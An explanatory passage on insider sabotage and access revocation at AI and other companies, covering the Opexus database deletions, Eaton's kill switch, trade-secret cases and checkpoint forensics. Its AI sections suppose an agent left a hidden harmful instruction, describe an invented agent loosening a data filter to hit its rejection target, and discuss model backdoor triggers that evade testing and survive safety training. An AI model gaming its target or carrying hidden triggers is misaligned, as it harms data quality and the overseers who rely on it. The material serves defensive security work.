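Time limits and small access groups reduce the access that remains when an employee leaves, but someone still has to revoke the rest. The 2005 study of computer saboteurs recommended that employers do this as soon as employment ends. In 2025, a company that stored data for US government agencies dismissed two brothers on the same call but revoked access for only one of them.

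### Opexus, February 2025

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. Prosecutors call it Company-1, and The Washington Times (2025), citing Bloomberg News, identified it as Opexus. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. After the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired both of them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

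The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed.

| Time on 18 February 2025 | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company fires the brothers, cuts Sohaib's remote connection and disables his Windows account. |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to get in and fails. Muneeb tells him that he is still connected. |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database, then deletes it. |
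| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases. |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases. |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies 1,805 files belonging to a federal agency from his work laptop to a USB drive. |

That is one database every 35 seconds, so the company would still have lost about 17 if it had cut him off after ten minutes. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* says the deletions took several hours, which does not match the times in the indictment.

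Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He has since tried to withdraw the plea. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm.

It is unclear why Muneeb could still get in. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that the company locked out Sohaib but forgot about his brother. The indictment says only that Muneeb was still connected, which could also be true if the company had disabled his account but left an open connection running. Either way, someone could have caught the mistake by checking that both men's connections had dropped. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*,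 the human resources representative left the call within two minutes, and the meeting software kept recording the brothers. Sohaib asked, "Still connected? Still on the VPN?", and Muneeb said he was pretty sure the company could recover the databases from daily backups.

Muneeb also had access that Opexus could not close by itself. Two days after his dismissal he allegedly tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop, and on 24 February he drove to Texas with an identity card from a government agency. Prosecutors also say he had taken about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and was still using them in December 2025 to get into strangers' email, airline and bank accounts. To stop that, the company would have had to reset the passwords of everyone on the list as well as close his own account.

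### Eaton, 2019

By August 2019, Davis Lu, a software developer at the power equipment company Eaton, had planted code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in, according to the Justice Department. He also wrote a "kill switch" to lock out every user if his name disappeared from the company's directory, the central list of staff accounts. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". On 9 September, Eaton dismissed him and disabled his credentials, which triggered the kill switch and locked out thousands of users around the world.

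The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* puts the losses from the code at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A judge sentenced the man who deployed it to four years in prison.

Tom's Hardware quotes a slightly different account from the department, in which the code activated when Eaton put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. If that version is right, suspending someone is no safer than dismissing them when this kind of code is in place, because both usually involve disabling an account.

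Eaton could have searched for the code before disabling the dismissed developer's account, which it could hardly have left open. A function that checks whether one person's account is active has to identify that person, so searching the servers for his account name might find it, though a careful author would disguise the name. Engineers can also disable the account in an isolated copy of the system and see what breaks, although a delay of a few days in the code would defeat a short test. A cruder option is to change the password, end his sessions and remove his permissions, but leave the directory entry marked as active until the search is finished. This would have locked Lu out without meeting the condition in his code, but it would not work against code that waits for its author to miss a login.

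### Apple's claim against a former engineer

Apple sued OpenAI and two OpenAI employees on 10 July 2026, alleging theft of trade secrets rather than sabotage (Apple, 2026). One of them, Chang Liu, had worked on iPhone hardware for eight years and left Apple on 22 January 2026 for a job at OpenAI. Apple says that he ignored its messages about returning equipment, kept a work laptop that its network already recognised, and used a colleague's work computer while she still worked at Apple.

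According to the complaint, he found on about 9 February that he could still open Apple's shared file storage. Apple's policy is to disable that access when someone leaves, and the company blames a previously unknown fault in how the system checked logins. Over several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files. Apple says it fixed the fault quickly once it knew, and that the fault had affected a few other users, who did not appear to have taken anything.

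OpenAI says Liu still had access because Apple had not fully revoked it, according to Raj in *'Careless': OpenAI hits back after Apple's lawsuit on trade secrets theft*. OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for technical help after he had left. In March they added him to a group chat, and he eventually asked to be removed because it was "highly irregular", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires back at Apple's trade secret lawsuit with chat logs*.

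The messages show that his former colleagues went on treating him as one of the team, a gap that closing his accounts would not fix. They do not disprove the claim that he downloaded files for his own use, and a fault in Apple's software would not have given him permission to do so. The allegations remain unproven, but AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reported that the judge said in October 2026 that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction.

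A saboteur could also have used the laptop, the colleague or the faulty login check. An employer that has not recovered a missing laptop can still remove it from the network's list of trusted devices. To find a fault like the one Apple describes, somebody has to try logging in to each important system with the closed account, because a system may still accept an account that the directory lists as disabled.

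### The order of the steps

In its catalogue of security controls, NIST tells organisations to disable a departing person's access within a period they set, revoke the person's credentials, recover property and keep control of the information the person managed. Organisations should also change the passwords of shared accounts when someone leaves the group and, in some cases, consider disabling accounts before giving notice. The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, from 2022, recommends a comprehensive termination procedure, and CISA's 2026 revision of its own guide covers hostile departures. Employers still have to put these steps in order. The sequence below suits the planned dismissal of somebody with powerful access.

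**Inventory.** Two or three people from outside the departing staff member's team list everything that person can use. They check the staff directory and then the machines, where they may find unlisted accounts. They include access granted by customers, cloud providers and partners. They finish the list before anyone closes any access, because the first closure may warn a possible saboteur, who could then search for the remaining routes at the same time as the company.

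Before the meeting, the same group has to copy the login records, code history and job settings to storage that the person cannot alter. Three minutes after deleting his first database, Muneeb Akhter allegedly asked how to clear the logs. To keep the copying quiet, the group should not ask the person's teammates to export the records.

**Scheduled jobs.** Before closing accounts, engineers then look for anything set to run later and for code that depends on the person's account. They check at this point because of cases like Eaton. They have to read familiar scripts as well as unfamiliar ones, since the Fannie Mae contractor hid his code at the bottom of a legitimate script. They should pause anything they find and keep a copy rather than delete it.

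As the meeting begins, one engineer closes every account and ends every open session at once, so that the departing staff member has no time to use one account or session after losing another. A second engineer then tries each one to confirm that it is closed. This takes a few minutes, and nobody should leave the call until it is done.

**Shared secrets.** The team should next change the passwords and keys that the person knew and other people still need. Doing this earlier would interrupt colleagues' work and might reveal the plan, but the 2005 study warned that a long delay would leave the person a way back in. In the same minute that it closes the accounts, the team should change the few secrets that allow deletion of important data. It should also replace secrets that the person could read but had no need to use, such as a stored list of customers' passwords.

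The company turns off the person's badge during the meeting and tells reception, because someone without an account can still use a colleague's unlocked computer. If the person works on site, somebody walks them out.

The company collects laptops and other devices last because it needs the person to hand them over. By then, the laptop should no longer connect to company systems. If the person works remotely, the company may wait days for the laptop to arrive by post. Somebody wiped both Akhter laptops three days after the dismissal, before the company got them back. Locking a laptop remotely can prevent this if the laptop is online to receive the command.

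The company should also tell colleagues that the person has left and must not receive files or questions about work. It doesn't need to give a reason.

This sequence needs at least a day of preparation, and probably more. If somebody is deleting checkpoints now, the company should close the accounts it knows about and accept the risk of a hidden trigger. It can reduce that risk in a few minutes by copying the latest checkpoint to storage that no ordinary account can change, which protects the copy from both the person and any code they have left.

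### What single sign-on does not close

Most large companies use single sign-on, which lets staff reach many systems through one login. Departures are much easier to handle because disabling one account blocks new logins to all of those systems. But many systems check the login only once. They then issue a token, a string of characters that proves the holder has logged in, and accept it until it expires. A browser session may last for hours, and a token that a programmer created for a script may have no expiry date.

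Other credentials bypass the login page. A cloud key lets a program read or delete stored files without a person present. A login key on a cluster may be in a file on each machine. Service accounts have their own passwords.

If credential $i$ expires at time $e_i$ and the company revokes it at time $r_i$, the person's access really ends at

$$T = \max_i \, \min(r_i, e_i)$$

$T$ is the moment when the last credential stops working. Revoking nine of ten credentials early does not change $T$ if the tenth never expires and nobody revokes it.

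AI agents add to the list of access to end when someone leaves. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as adjusting settings, starting jobs and reading the results. Some agents use permissions delegated by an employee, and others have a service account. An agent may keep copies of keys in its working files or start other agents. It may also keep running after its owner leaves, with nobody reading its reports.

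A malicious employee could also leave an agent an instruction to do something harmful if he stops checking in. That would be a logic bomb written in plain language, so a search for suspicious code might miss it. Nobody appears to have reported such a case, but the possibility is a reason to read an agent's instructions when an employee leaves.

### One researcher's access

Tomas, an invented researcher, maintains the filters that keep bad text out of a training dataset. His company dismisses him at 10 a.m. on a Monday and disables only his main account. Its older systems keep their own lists of keys and do not check the staff directory.

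| What Tomas has | What it can reach | After the main account closes |
|---|---|---|
| Main account | Email, chat and the remote connection | No new logins |
| Open session on the code site | Training code | Works until 10 p.m. |
| Personal token for the code site | Training code | Still works, with no expiry |
| Login key for the cluster | 40 machines and their storage | Still works from inside the network |
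| Cloud key in an old script | Stored checkpoints, including deletion | Still works from anywhere |
| Nightly clean-up job on a service account | Old checkpoints | Still runs |
| Password for the filter service account | Training dataset | Still works from inside the network |
| Agent using permissions he delegated | Data settings | Renews its own access for 30 days |
| Agent on a team service account | Test runs | Still runs |

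Only one of the nine access routes closes immediately. Another closes that night and a third after 30 days. The other six stay open until someone closes them.

Tomas cannot use the cluster key or the filter password directly from home, because the company's remote connection depends on his main account. The cloud key is the most dangerous credential he still has, because he could use it from his own computer to delete the checkpoints in a minute or two. He could also use the code token to submit a change that runs inside the network later, unless the code site requires a second person to approve it.

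Tomas's delegated agent could do harm even if he is honest. He told it to keep the filter from rejecting more than 5 per cent of new text. On Wednesday a contractor delivers a batch full of spam, the rejection rate rises, and the agent loosens the filter to bring it down. Tomas would have noticed this in the agent's daily report, which now goes to a closed mailbox.

If the security team reacts by shutting down everything with Tomas's name on it, including the clean-up job, the training run will stop in five days because its storage will be full. The run saves a 5-terabyte checkpoint every two hours, or 60 terabytes a day, and only 300 terabytes are free. Engineers may then suspect Tomas of sabotage, when the security team's shutdown caused the failure.

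Under the better plan, the team handles each item separately. At 10 a.m. the team ends his session, deletes the token, removes the login key from all 40 machines and deactivates the cloud key. Deactivating the cloud key is safer than deleting it because engineers can reactivate it if something important turns out to depend on it. The team changes the filter password and gives his colleagues the new one. It assigns the clean-up job to a new owner, who reads it first. It also stops both agents until someone has saved and read their instructions, decided whether the work is still needed and put a named employee in charge.

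An AI agent that uses an employee's permissions can lose them when the employee leaves, but the logs may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. Giving the agent its own account makes the logs clearer, but the agent can easily stay active after its owner leaves. A reasonable compromise is to give each agent its own account, record who is responsible for it, and make its permissions expire every few days unless that person is still employed and renews them.

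### Immediate, staged and delayed revocation

Immediate revocation ends all access when staff are given notice, or just before. Many US employers already do this, and some staff first learn that they have lost their jobs when they cannot log in (Ars Technica, *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired*, 2026). That is an unkind way to find out, and it gains only a few minutes of security over closing accounts as the meeting starts. Closing accounts at the start of the meeting is right when the person being dismissed can delete important data. Immediate revocation is also right when damage is under way, but it works badly against a weak suspicion because it is close to a public accusation and stops useful work.

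Staged revocation takes away the most dangerous permissions first. A company could remove Tomas's power to delete checkpoints and change the dataset but leave his email, chat and read access. OpenAI restricted access in stages in its October 2026 case. Like a temporary suspension in a biology laboratory, this is usually the best response when the evidence is thin. It warns the suspect, though less clearly if the company applies the change to a whole team as part of a routine tightening of permissions. It fails if the company misjudges which permissions are dangerous, since someone who can read a stored password may be able to use it to delete files.

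Delayed revocation deliberately leaves access open. In an investigation, this may be the only way to learn who is using an account. It is defensible if the company can undo whatever the person does, for instance from protected copies, and if somebody is watching who can cut the connection. Watching alone is not enough, because at the speed alleged at Opexus, a company whose observer took five minutes to react would lose eight or nine databases. When access stays open by accident, as at Opexus, none of these protections are in place.

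The most common form of delay is an ordinary notice period, which lets a person finish work and train a successor. This is sensible for most staff, but Apple's earlier lawsuit against another engineer, Di Liu, shows how hard it is to decide who is safe. Liu allegedly copied thousands of documents during the two weeks after he resigned, when he still had his work laptop, according to California Insider's *Apple Sues Former Employee for Allegedly Stealing Proprietary Information*. In its complaint, Apple (2025) says it would have ended his access if he had admitted that he was going to Snap, which makes augmented reality glasses.

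Apple has also treated departing executives differently from one another. Tang Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief and the other individual defendant in the 2026 lawsuit, gave notice in late 2023, and Apple let him stay for a transition. The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’* reported that Apple quickly showed out Paul Meade, the head of its smart glasses work, when he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

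If an employer decides whether to revoke access based on where people say they are going, those who hide their plans can keep their access. Apple alleges that Tan told recruits not to mention their new jobs, and that he and his colleagues shared an internal Apple document on its departure procedures with people who had not yet resigned. OpenAI rejects the allegations against him. Whether or not they are true, an employer should assume that a departing engineer knows its procedure, and should base what it revokes on the person's permissions. An engineer who can delete checkpoints should lose that power on the day she resigns, whether she is joining a competitor or retiring, but can keep her email and read access while she hands over her work.

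## Securing devices, evidence and suspect models, 2023 to 2026

After a company closes a suspected saboteur's accounts, evidence of what that person did remains on laptops and servers, in badge records and perhaps on a personal phone. Some of it will soon disappear even if the suspect does nothing, because clean-up software deletes old checkpoints, cameras record over last month's footage, and the IT department may wipe a returned laptop for reuse. The company also has to take custody of the damaged model, which investigators want to keep unchanged and engineers want to repair.

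AI companies have published little about how they handled evidence of sabotage. Two theft cases are much better documented. Linwei Ding took trade secrets from Google, and xAI accuses Xuechen Li, a former engineer, of taking trade secrets from it. Neither case is about sabotage, but both companies had to secure the same kinds of laptops, accounts and logs as they would in a sabotage case.

### Linwei Ding and Google

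Ding wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. He evaded Google's monitoring for such transfers by copying text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The Justice Department's superseding indictment of February 2025 gives this order of events.

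| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Ding, who is in China, uploads more files to a second personal account. |
| 4, 6 and 8 December | A colleague scans his badge at a Google building in the United States, so that he seems to be at work. |
| 8 December | Google has noticed the latest upload and questions him. He signs a statement that he has deleted every copy. |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. |
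| 26 December | He resigns. |
| 29 December | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It suspends his network access, locks his laptop remotely, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads. |
| 4 January 2024 | Google's security staff collect his work laptop and mobile device from his home. |
| 6 January | FBI agents search the home with a warrant and seize his electronic devices. |
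| 13 January | The FBI searches both personal accounts with another warrant and finds the files in the first. |

Google's weakest step was the statement of 8 December, titled a "Self-Deletion Affidavit". Asking an employee to delete files is reasonable if the company only wants its secrets back, but it means asking a suspect to destroy evidence the company might later need to prove a crime. Ding had not deleted the files, and prosecutors said he downloaded them to his own computer later in December, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Google could have searched his past uploads on 8 December instead of three weeks later. It knew of only one odd upload at the time, and Ding had said he was staying, but searching one person's records is not a large job.

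Google's logs made up for much of this. The main uploads had ended almost eight months before anyone looked for them, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have found no record of them. The camera footage of the badge scans was between 21 and 25 days old when investigators watched it, and many camera systems would have recorded over it by then. Google also had an automatic alert for an account that connects from one place while its owner's badge is in another, but it is unclear whether the alert went off. Badge records gave Ding an alibi and could just as easily place an innocent person at the scene, so anyone investigating sabotage should check them against footage before relying on them.

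In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that he found too little evidence that Ding, at the time of the thefts, knew or intended that they would benefit the Chinese government. The indictment's main evidence on that point, a presentation and an application to a Chinese talent programme, dated from at least six months after the main uploads ended. Sabotage investigators may have the same problem proving intent. An angry message sent in June is weak evidence of why an engineer changed a data filter in January, so investigators need to save messages from around the date of each change.

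On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months. He also ordered more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

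### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI used a civil court to reach an engineer's personal devices. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI that would start on 19 August 2025. xAI says that its routine monitoring detected a breach on 11 August, that it promptly asked him to return its files, and that he later admitted in writing to taking them and trying to cover his tracks, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, the company sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and violation of a California computer law.

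Five days later Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Within three business days, Li had to hand over his personal devices, email and cloud storage for up to 14 days so that an examiner could search them for xAI's information. He also had to supply the passwords, leave them unchanged, and list every place he had kept the company's files. The order barred him from deleting anything relevant, and from working on generative AI at a competitor until xAI had confirmed that all its information was gone.

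Lin's order also protected Li. It covered only devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and he could buy a new phone if he moved nothing to it from the old one. If a device held messages to his lawyer, an outside examiner could copy the device and remove those messages. Li could also object that handing something over would incriminate him. This was a serious concern because he also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

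A civil order can move slowly enough to give a suspect time to destroy evidence. By the deadline for handing over his devices, Li had known for more than three weeks that xAI wanted its files back, which was long enough to wipe a phone. By comparison, the FBI searched Ding's home eight days after Google found the main uploads. The order against Li also allowed the examiner to delete xAI's information. An employer that wants proof as well as its files back should insist on a complete copy before anyone deletes anything.

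The outcome of the suit against Li is unclear, and xAI's allegations against him remain unproven. On 15 June 2026, Lin permanently dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation during his recruitment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. OpenAI says Li never worked there, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*.

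### What an employer may take without a court

An employer can normally lock, collect and copy a laptop it owns and has issued to an employee, subject to its own policies and local privacy law. Owning the laptop does not give it the right to enter the employee's home to fetch it. Servers are simpler if the company owns them. If it rents them, whether the cloud provider must preserve a disk or hand over its own access records depends on the contract, so the company should read the contract before an incident.

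A personal phone belongs to the employee even if it contains work messages. To examine it, the employer needs the owner's consent, a court order like the one against Li, or police with a warrant. Consent should be in writing and state what the examiner may look at, because an employee who hands over a phone during a tense meeting may later say she had no choice.

Searching a personal cloud account requires separate legal authority from searching a device, because a provider holds the data. The FBI obtained a warrant for the contents of Ding's accounts even though his employer, Google, hosted them. Any employer that also sells email or storage should treat a suspect's private account as it would any other customer's. US police can require a provider to preserve an account for 90 days while they apply for a warrant. A private employer can only ask the provider to preserve it, which is a practical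 reason to call the police early when the important evidence is probably in a personal account.

### Chain of custody, step by step

In the invented case, Petra, the engineer under suspicion, hands her work laptop to an examiner from outside her team at 10:05 on a Monday.

1. She records the serial number, the time, who gave her the laptop and whether it is switched on, and photographs it.
2. She isolates it from every network so that nobody can wipe it remotely. If it is running, she decides whether to copy its memory before shutting it down, because the key to an encrypted disk may be there.
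3. She makes an image, a complete copy of the disk that includes whatever remains of deleted files. A write blocker, a device that lets data out but not in, keeps her from altering the original.
4. She computes the image's hash and writes it in the record.
5. She seals the laptop in a locked store, puts the image somewhere nobody can overwrite it, and works only on a second copy.
6. Whenever the laptop or an image changes hands, both people sign a log with the time and the reason.

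The hash settles a particular argument. If Petra's lawyer suggests that somebody planted a script on the image in March, the examiner can compute the hash again. With a common method called SHA-256, the chance that an altered copy would produce the same hash by accident is

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

so a match effectively proves that the image has not changed since that Monday. It proves nothing about the previous weekend. If a manager had already searched the laptop, the hash would faithfully preserve his changes along with Petra's. This is why the record has to begin when the company first touches the device, and why an honest note that someone opened it on Saturday is better than a gap.

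These steps need adjusting for real machines. Many newer laptops have encrypted storage that can't be removed, so the examiner has to copy it while the laptop is running and record what that changed. Solid-state drives can also erase deleted data on their own while powered, so delay risks losing evidence.

A cluster of a thousand machines is too large to remove and lock away, but an examiner can image the few machines that the evidence points to and collect logs and a hashed list of installed software from the rest. If the machines are rented, she has to copy their disks before the company returns them, because the provider will wipe them for the next customer.

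### Legal hold

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a dispute. In the United States, the duty to preserve them begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone files one. A company that suspects sabotage can usually foresee two suits, its own against the saboteur and one from an employee who says it falsely accused her. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party carelessly loses electronic records, a court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

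Besides emailing staff an instruction to preserve records, somebody has to switch off the automatic deletion of chat messages, logs, camera footage and checkpoints, and tell the IT department not to reissue the suspect's laptop. The suspect normally has relevant records and should receive the instruction too, but only after the examiner has made copies, because the instruction reveals the inquiry. The hold also covers records that embarrass the company, such as a manager's reply to an engineer who had reported strange failures months earlier.

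Checkpoints make an unlimited hold impractical. In the invented case of Tomas, the dismissed researcher, keeping every checkpoint would fill the storage in five days, while keeping one a day would make it last 60. The company could reasonably keep one a day, plus every checkpoint from the nights when something went wrong, if a lawyer approves the rule and someone records the reasons. Without that approval and record, the suspect may later argue that the company discarded a checkpoint that would have cleared him.

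### Finding the last trustworthy checkpoint

The damaged model goes through the same procedure. The team saves and hashes the suspect checkpoints, code, settings and dataset. Engineers then attempt repairs only on copies, so that they don't destroy evidence.

They first look for a checkpoint from before the tampering. Crude damage to the weights is fairly easy to date. Banerjee and Aarne point out that setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and that adding random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's error. Developers routinely record that error at each checkpoint, so the jump stands out. If the fault persists once it appears and a test reliably detects it, engineers can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the series that cannot contain the start, and repeat. Sixty days of training with a checkpoint every two hours gives 720 checkpoints, and the search needs at most

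$$\lceil \log_2 720 \rceil = 10$$

tests. However, this finds the first visible symptom, and a saboteur may have begun earlier with changes that did nothing noticeable, as Tim Lloyd apparently did at Omega. The safer starting point is a checkpoint from before the suspect first had the access needed to cause the damage, or at least before the first unexplained change in the logs.

Engineers then compare everything the run used with signed records of what it should have used, by hashing each code file, dataset file and installed library and looking for mismatches. They need to include the software on each machine, because former ByteDance engineers say they found an altered library on one of theirs. Someone other than the suspect also has to read the changes the suspect made openly, because those will match the signed records.

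Engineers can then rerun part of the training from the trusted checkpoint, on clean machines, with the same examples in the same order. They should run one stretch twice first, to learn how much two honest runs differ. Choosing stretches at random works badly. Suppose that someone tampered with 8 of the 720 two-hour stretches and the team reruns a random 5 per cent of them. Each tampered stretch has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of missing all eight is about

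$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

The logs are a much better guide, because they show when the suspect's accounts were active.

A rerun can also help in court. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses the trouble victims of theft have proving that a rival's model uses their secrets. A victim of sabotage, by contrast, has its own model and can train it with and without the suspect's change. If the failure appears only with the change, the company has evidence that the change caused it and some measure of the damage, though one pair of runs might differ by chance.

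### Why a clean test does not prove a clean model

Tampering may also have taught the model a hidden behaviour that leaves its ordinary performance intact. Testers can ask it thousands of questions and look for suspicious answers, or examine the weights for patterns that suggest a hidden trigger. A trigger is much harder to find than a general political bias, which should show up because it affects so many answers. Banerjee and Aarne describe triggers that work only when two conditions are both met, one of which, such as a particular company's name, would never occur in the developer's own tests.

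Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

possible triggers of three fragments, and at a million tests a second it would take about four years to try them all. Testers can do better by searching for the kind of behaviour a particular suspect might have wanted, or by studying the examples he added. Even that may fail, because Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a model learned a trigger and a harmful response although neither appeared in its training data.

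A clean result should therefore make the team somewhat less suspicious. Suppose investigators put the chance of a hidden trigger at 30 per cent, and their tests would find 40 per cent of such triggers and never raise a false alarm. After a clean test the chance is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 0.20$$

These figures are guesses, and the 40 per cent is the hardest to defend, because nobody knows how many triggers the tests have missed. Further training on good data may not remove a trigger. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviour into models, and it survived later safety training.

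### The price of going back

Assume that the last trustworthy checkpoint is 60 days old, and that the run uses 10,000 chips at two dollars per chip per hour. Discarding the later work loses

$$60 \times 24 \times 10{,}000 = 14{,}400{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

or $28.8 million. The second attempt may be cheaper because engineers have already solved some problems, but the figure leaves out their salaries and the cost of releasing the model two months late.

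If there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden trigger, going back makes financial sense when the trigger would do more than about $141 million of damage, because the rerun costs 20 per cent of that. Nobody knows how much damage a trigger would do. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne invented, a company discovers after nine months that its coding model has been planting security flaws, and its customers can no longer trust anything the model wrote. That would cost far more than $141 million, whereas a trigger that makes a chatbot rude would cost far less.

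A manager comparing the two is likely to accept the doubtful model. Discarding it would take a certain $28.8 million out of this year's budget and delay a release that other people are waiting for. The damage from keeping it is uncertain, would come later and would fall mostly on customers. The manager can also show the board a clean test result. A manager can make this choice in good faith and will sometimes be right, because discarding two months of work over every unexplained login would let a saboteur do great damage with very little effort.

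The same pressure affects the choice of checkpoint. Restarting from a day earlier costs another $480,000, which gives engineers a reason to believe that the tampering began late. The person who decides when it began should not be responsible for the release, and the company should decide what evidence it will require before it has the results. It can also train a replacement from the old checkpoint while restricting the suspect model to closely monitored experiments. It then has to keep the suspect model's output out of other training datasets, or it may have to discard the models trained on them too.

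## The recording device at OpenAI and the call to the FBI, October 2026

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding a recorder in a meeting room used by the company's executives. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with sabotage, and a recorder captures conversations but does not damage the company's work. He has pleaded not guilty, and the charge has not been proved.

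The case is still useful to an institution that suspects sabotage, because OpenAI called the FBI while the suspect was on its staff and timed his dismissal to suit the investigation. Yale and ByteDance dismissed their suspects after internal inquiries, and no police investigation of either man has been reported.

### From discovery to arrest

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a team that searches OpenAI's offices for listening devices found the recorder on 30 September. It was in a USB port on the back of a television, behind toilet paper. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording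 Device at OpenAI* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 to 30 September 2026 | Someone uses a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, test and disguise a recorder. |
| About 28 September | Alfozan allegedly plugs the recorder into the television. |
| 30 September | OpenAI finds it. |
| 5 October | A hidden camera records him looking behind the television. |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him, and OpenAI dismisses him. |
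| 13 October | The complaint becomes public, and he appears in court for the first time. |
| 19 October | A judge refuses bail. |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty. |
| 24 November | The same judge orders his release on a $1 million bond. |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to send him back to jail, with a hearing due on 3 December. |
| 20 January 2027 | His trial is due to start, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. |

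The meeting room had no camera in September. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors also say he asked an internal AI tool for the locations, capacities and calendars of meeting rooms. OpenAI says its models helped it understand the device and identify the employee who planted it.

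At that point the evidence was suggestive but fairly weak. Many employees walk past meeting rooms, and some need to know how many people a room holds. If OpenAI had confronted Alfozan on 30 September, he could have denied everything and thrown away whatever he had at home.

### Watching before confronting

OpenAI put a camera in the room after finding the device, according to ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*. On 5 October it recorded Alfozan looking behind the television, but the recorder was no longer there. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. This was much stronger evidence than the earlier footage, and OpenAI had it within five days. At Michigan, the police took 40 days to install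 cameras, which caught Vipul Bhrigu the next morning.

A company that copies this method in California should use a hidden camera that records no sound. The state requires consent to record confidential conversations, so a camera with a microphone could put the company in the same legal trouble as its suspect.

OpenAI told Fortune that it limited which systems and areas of the office Alfozan could use, cut him off from its network, put him on leave and recovered its equipment from him. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) adds that the restrictions came in stages before a full suspension, which is a likely reading of what OpenAI told Fortune. The company's public statement of 13 October mentions only the dismissal. Neither Fortune nor Daily Pakistan dates the steps, so it is unclear how much access Alfozan still had on 5 October.

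OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, the day of his arrest, a date it chose with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. On the same day it announced that it had fired three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, a separate matter that CNA also reported.

Forlini calls Alfozan's return to the room a continued breakdown in security. The hidden camera suggests that somebody expected him to come back, in which case leaving the room open may have been deliberate. But he never had permission to use that room, so a lock that opened only for a short list of badges might have kept him out in September.

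Police can ask a company to leave an account open, but in the United States they normally need a court order to compel it. The company can therefore set conditions for waiting. It might tell investigators that it will revoke a suspect's delete permissions that afternoon, leave his email open for a week, and close everything immediately if he copies a large file or books a flight. Both sides also need to know who can make that decision in the middle of the night.

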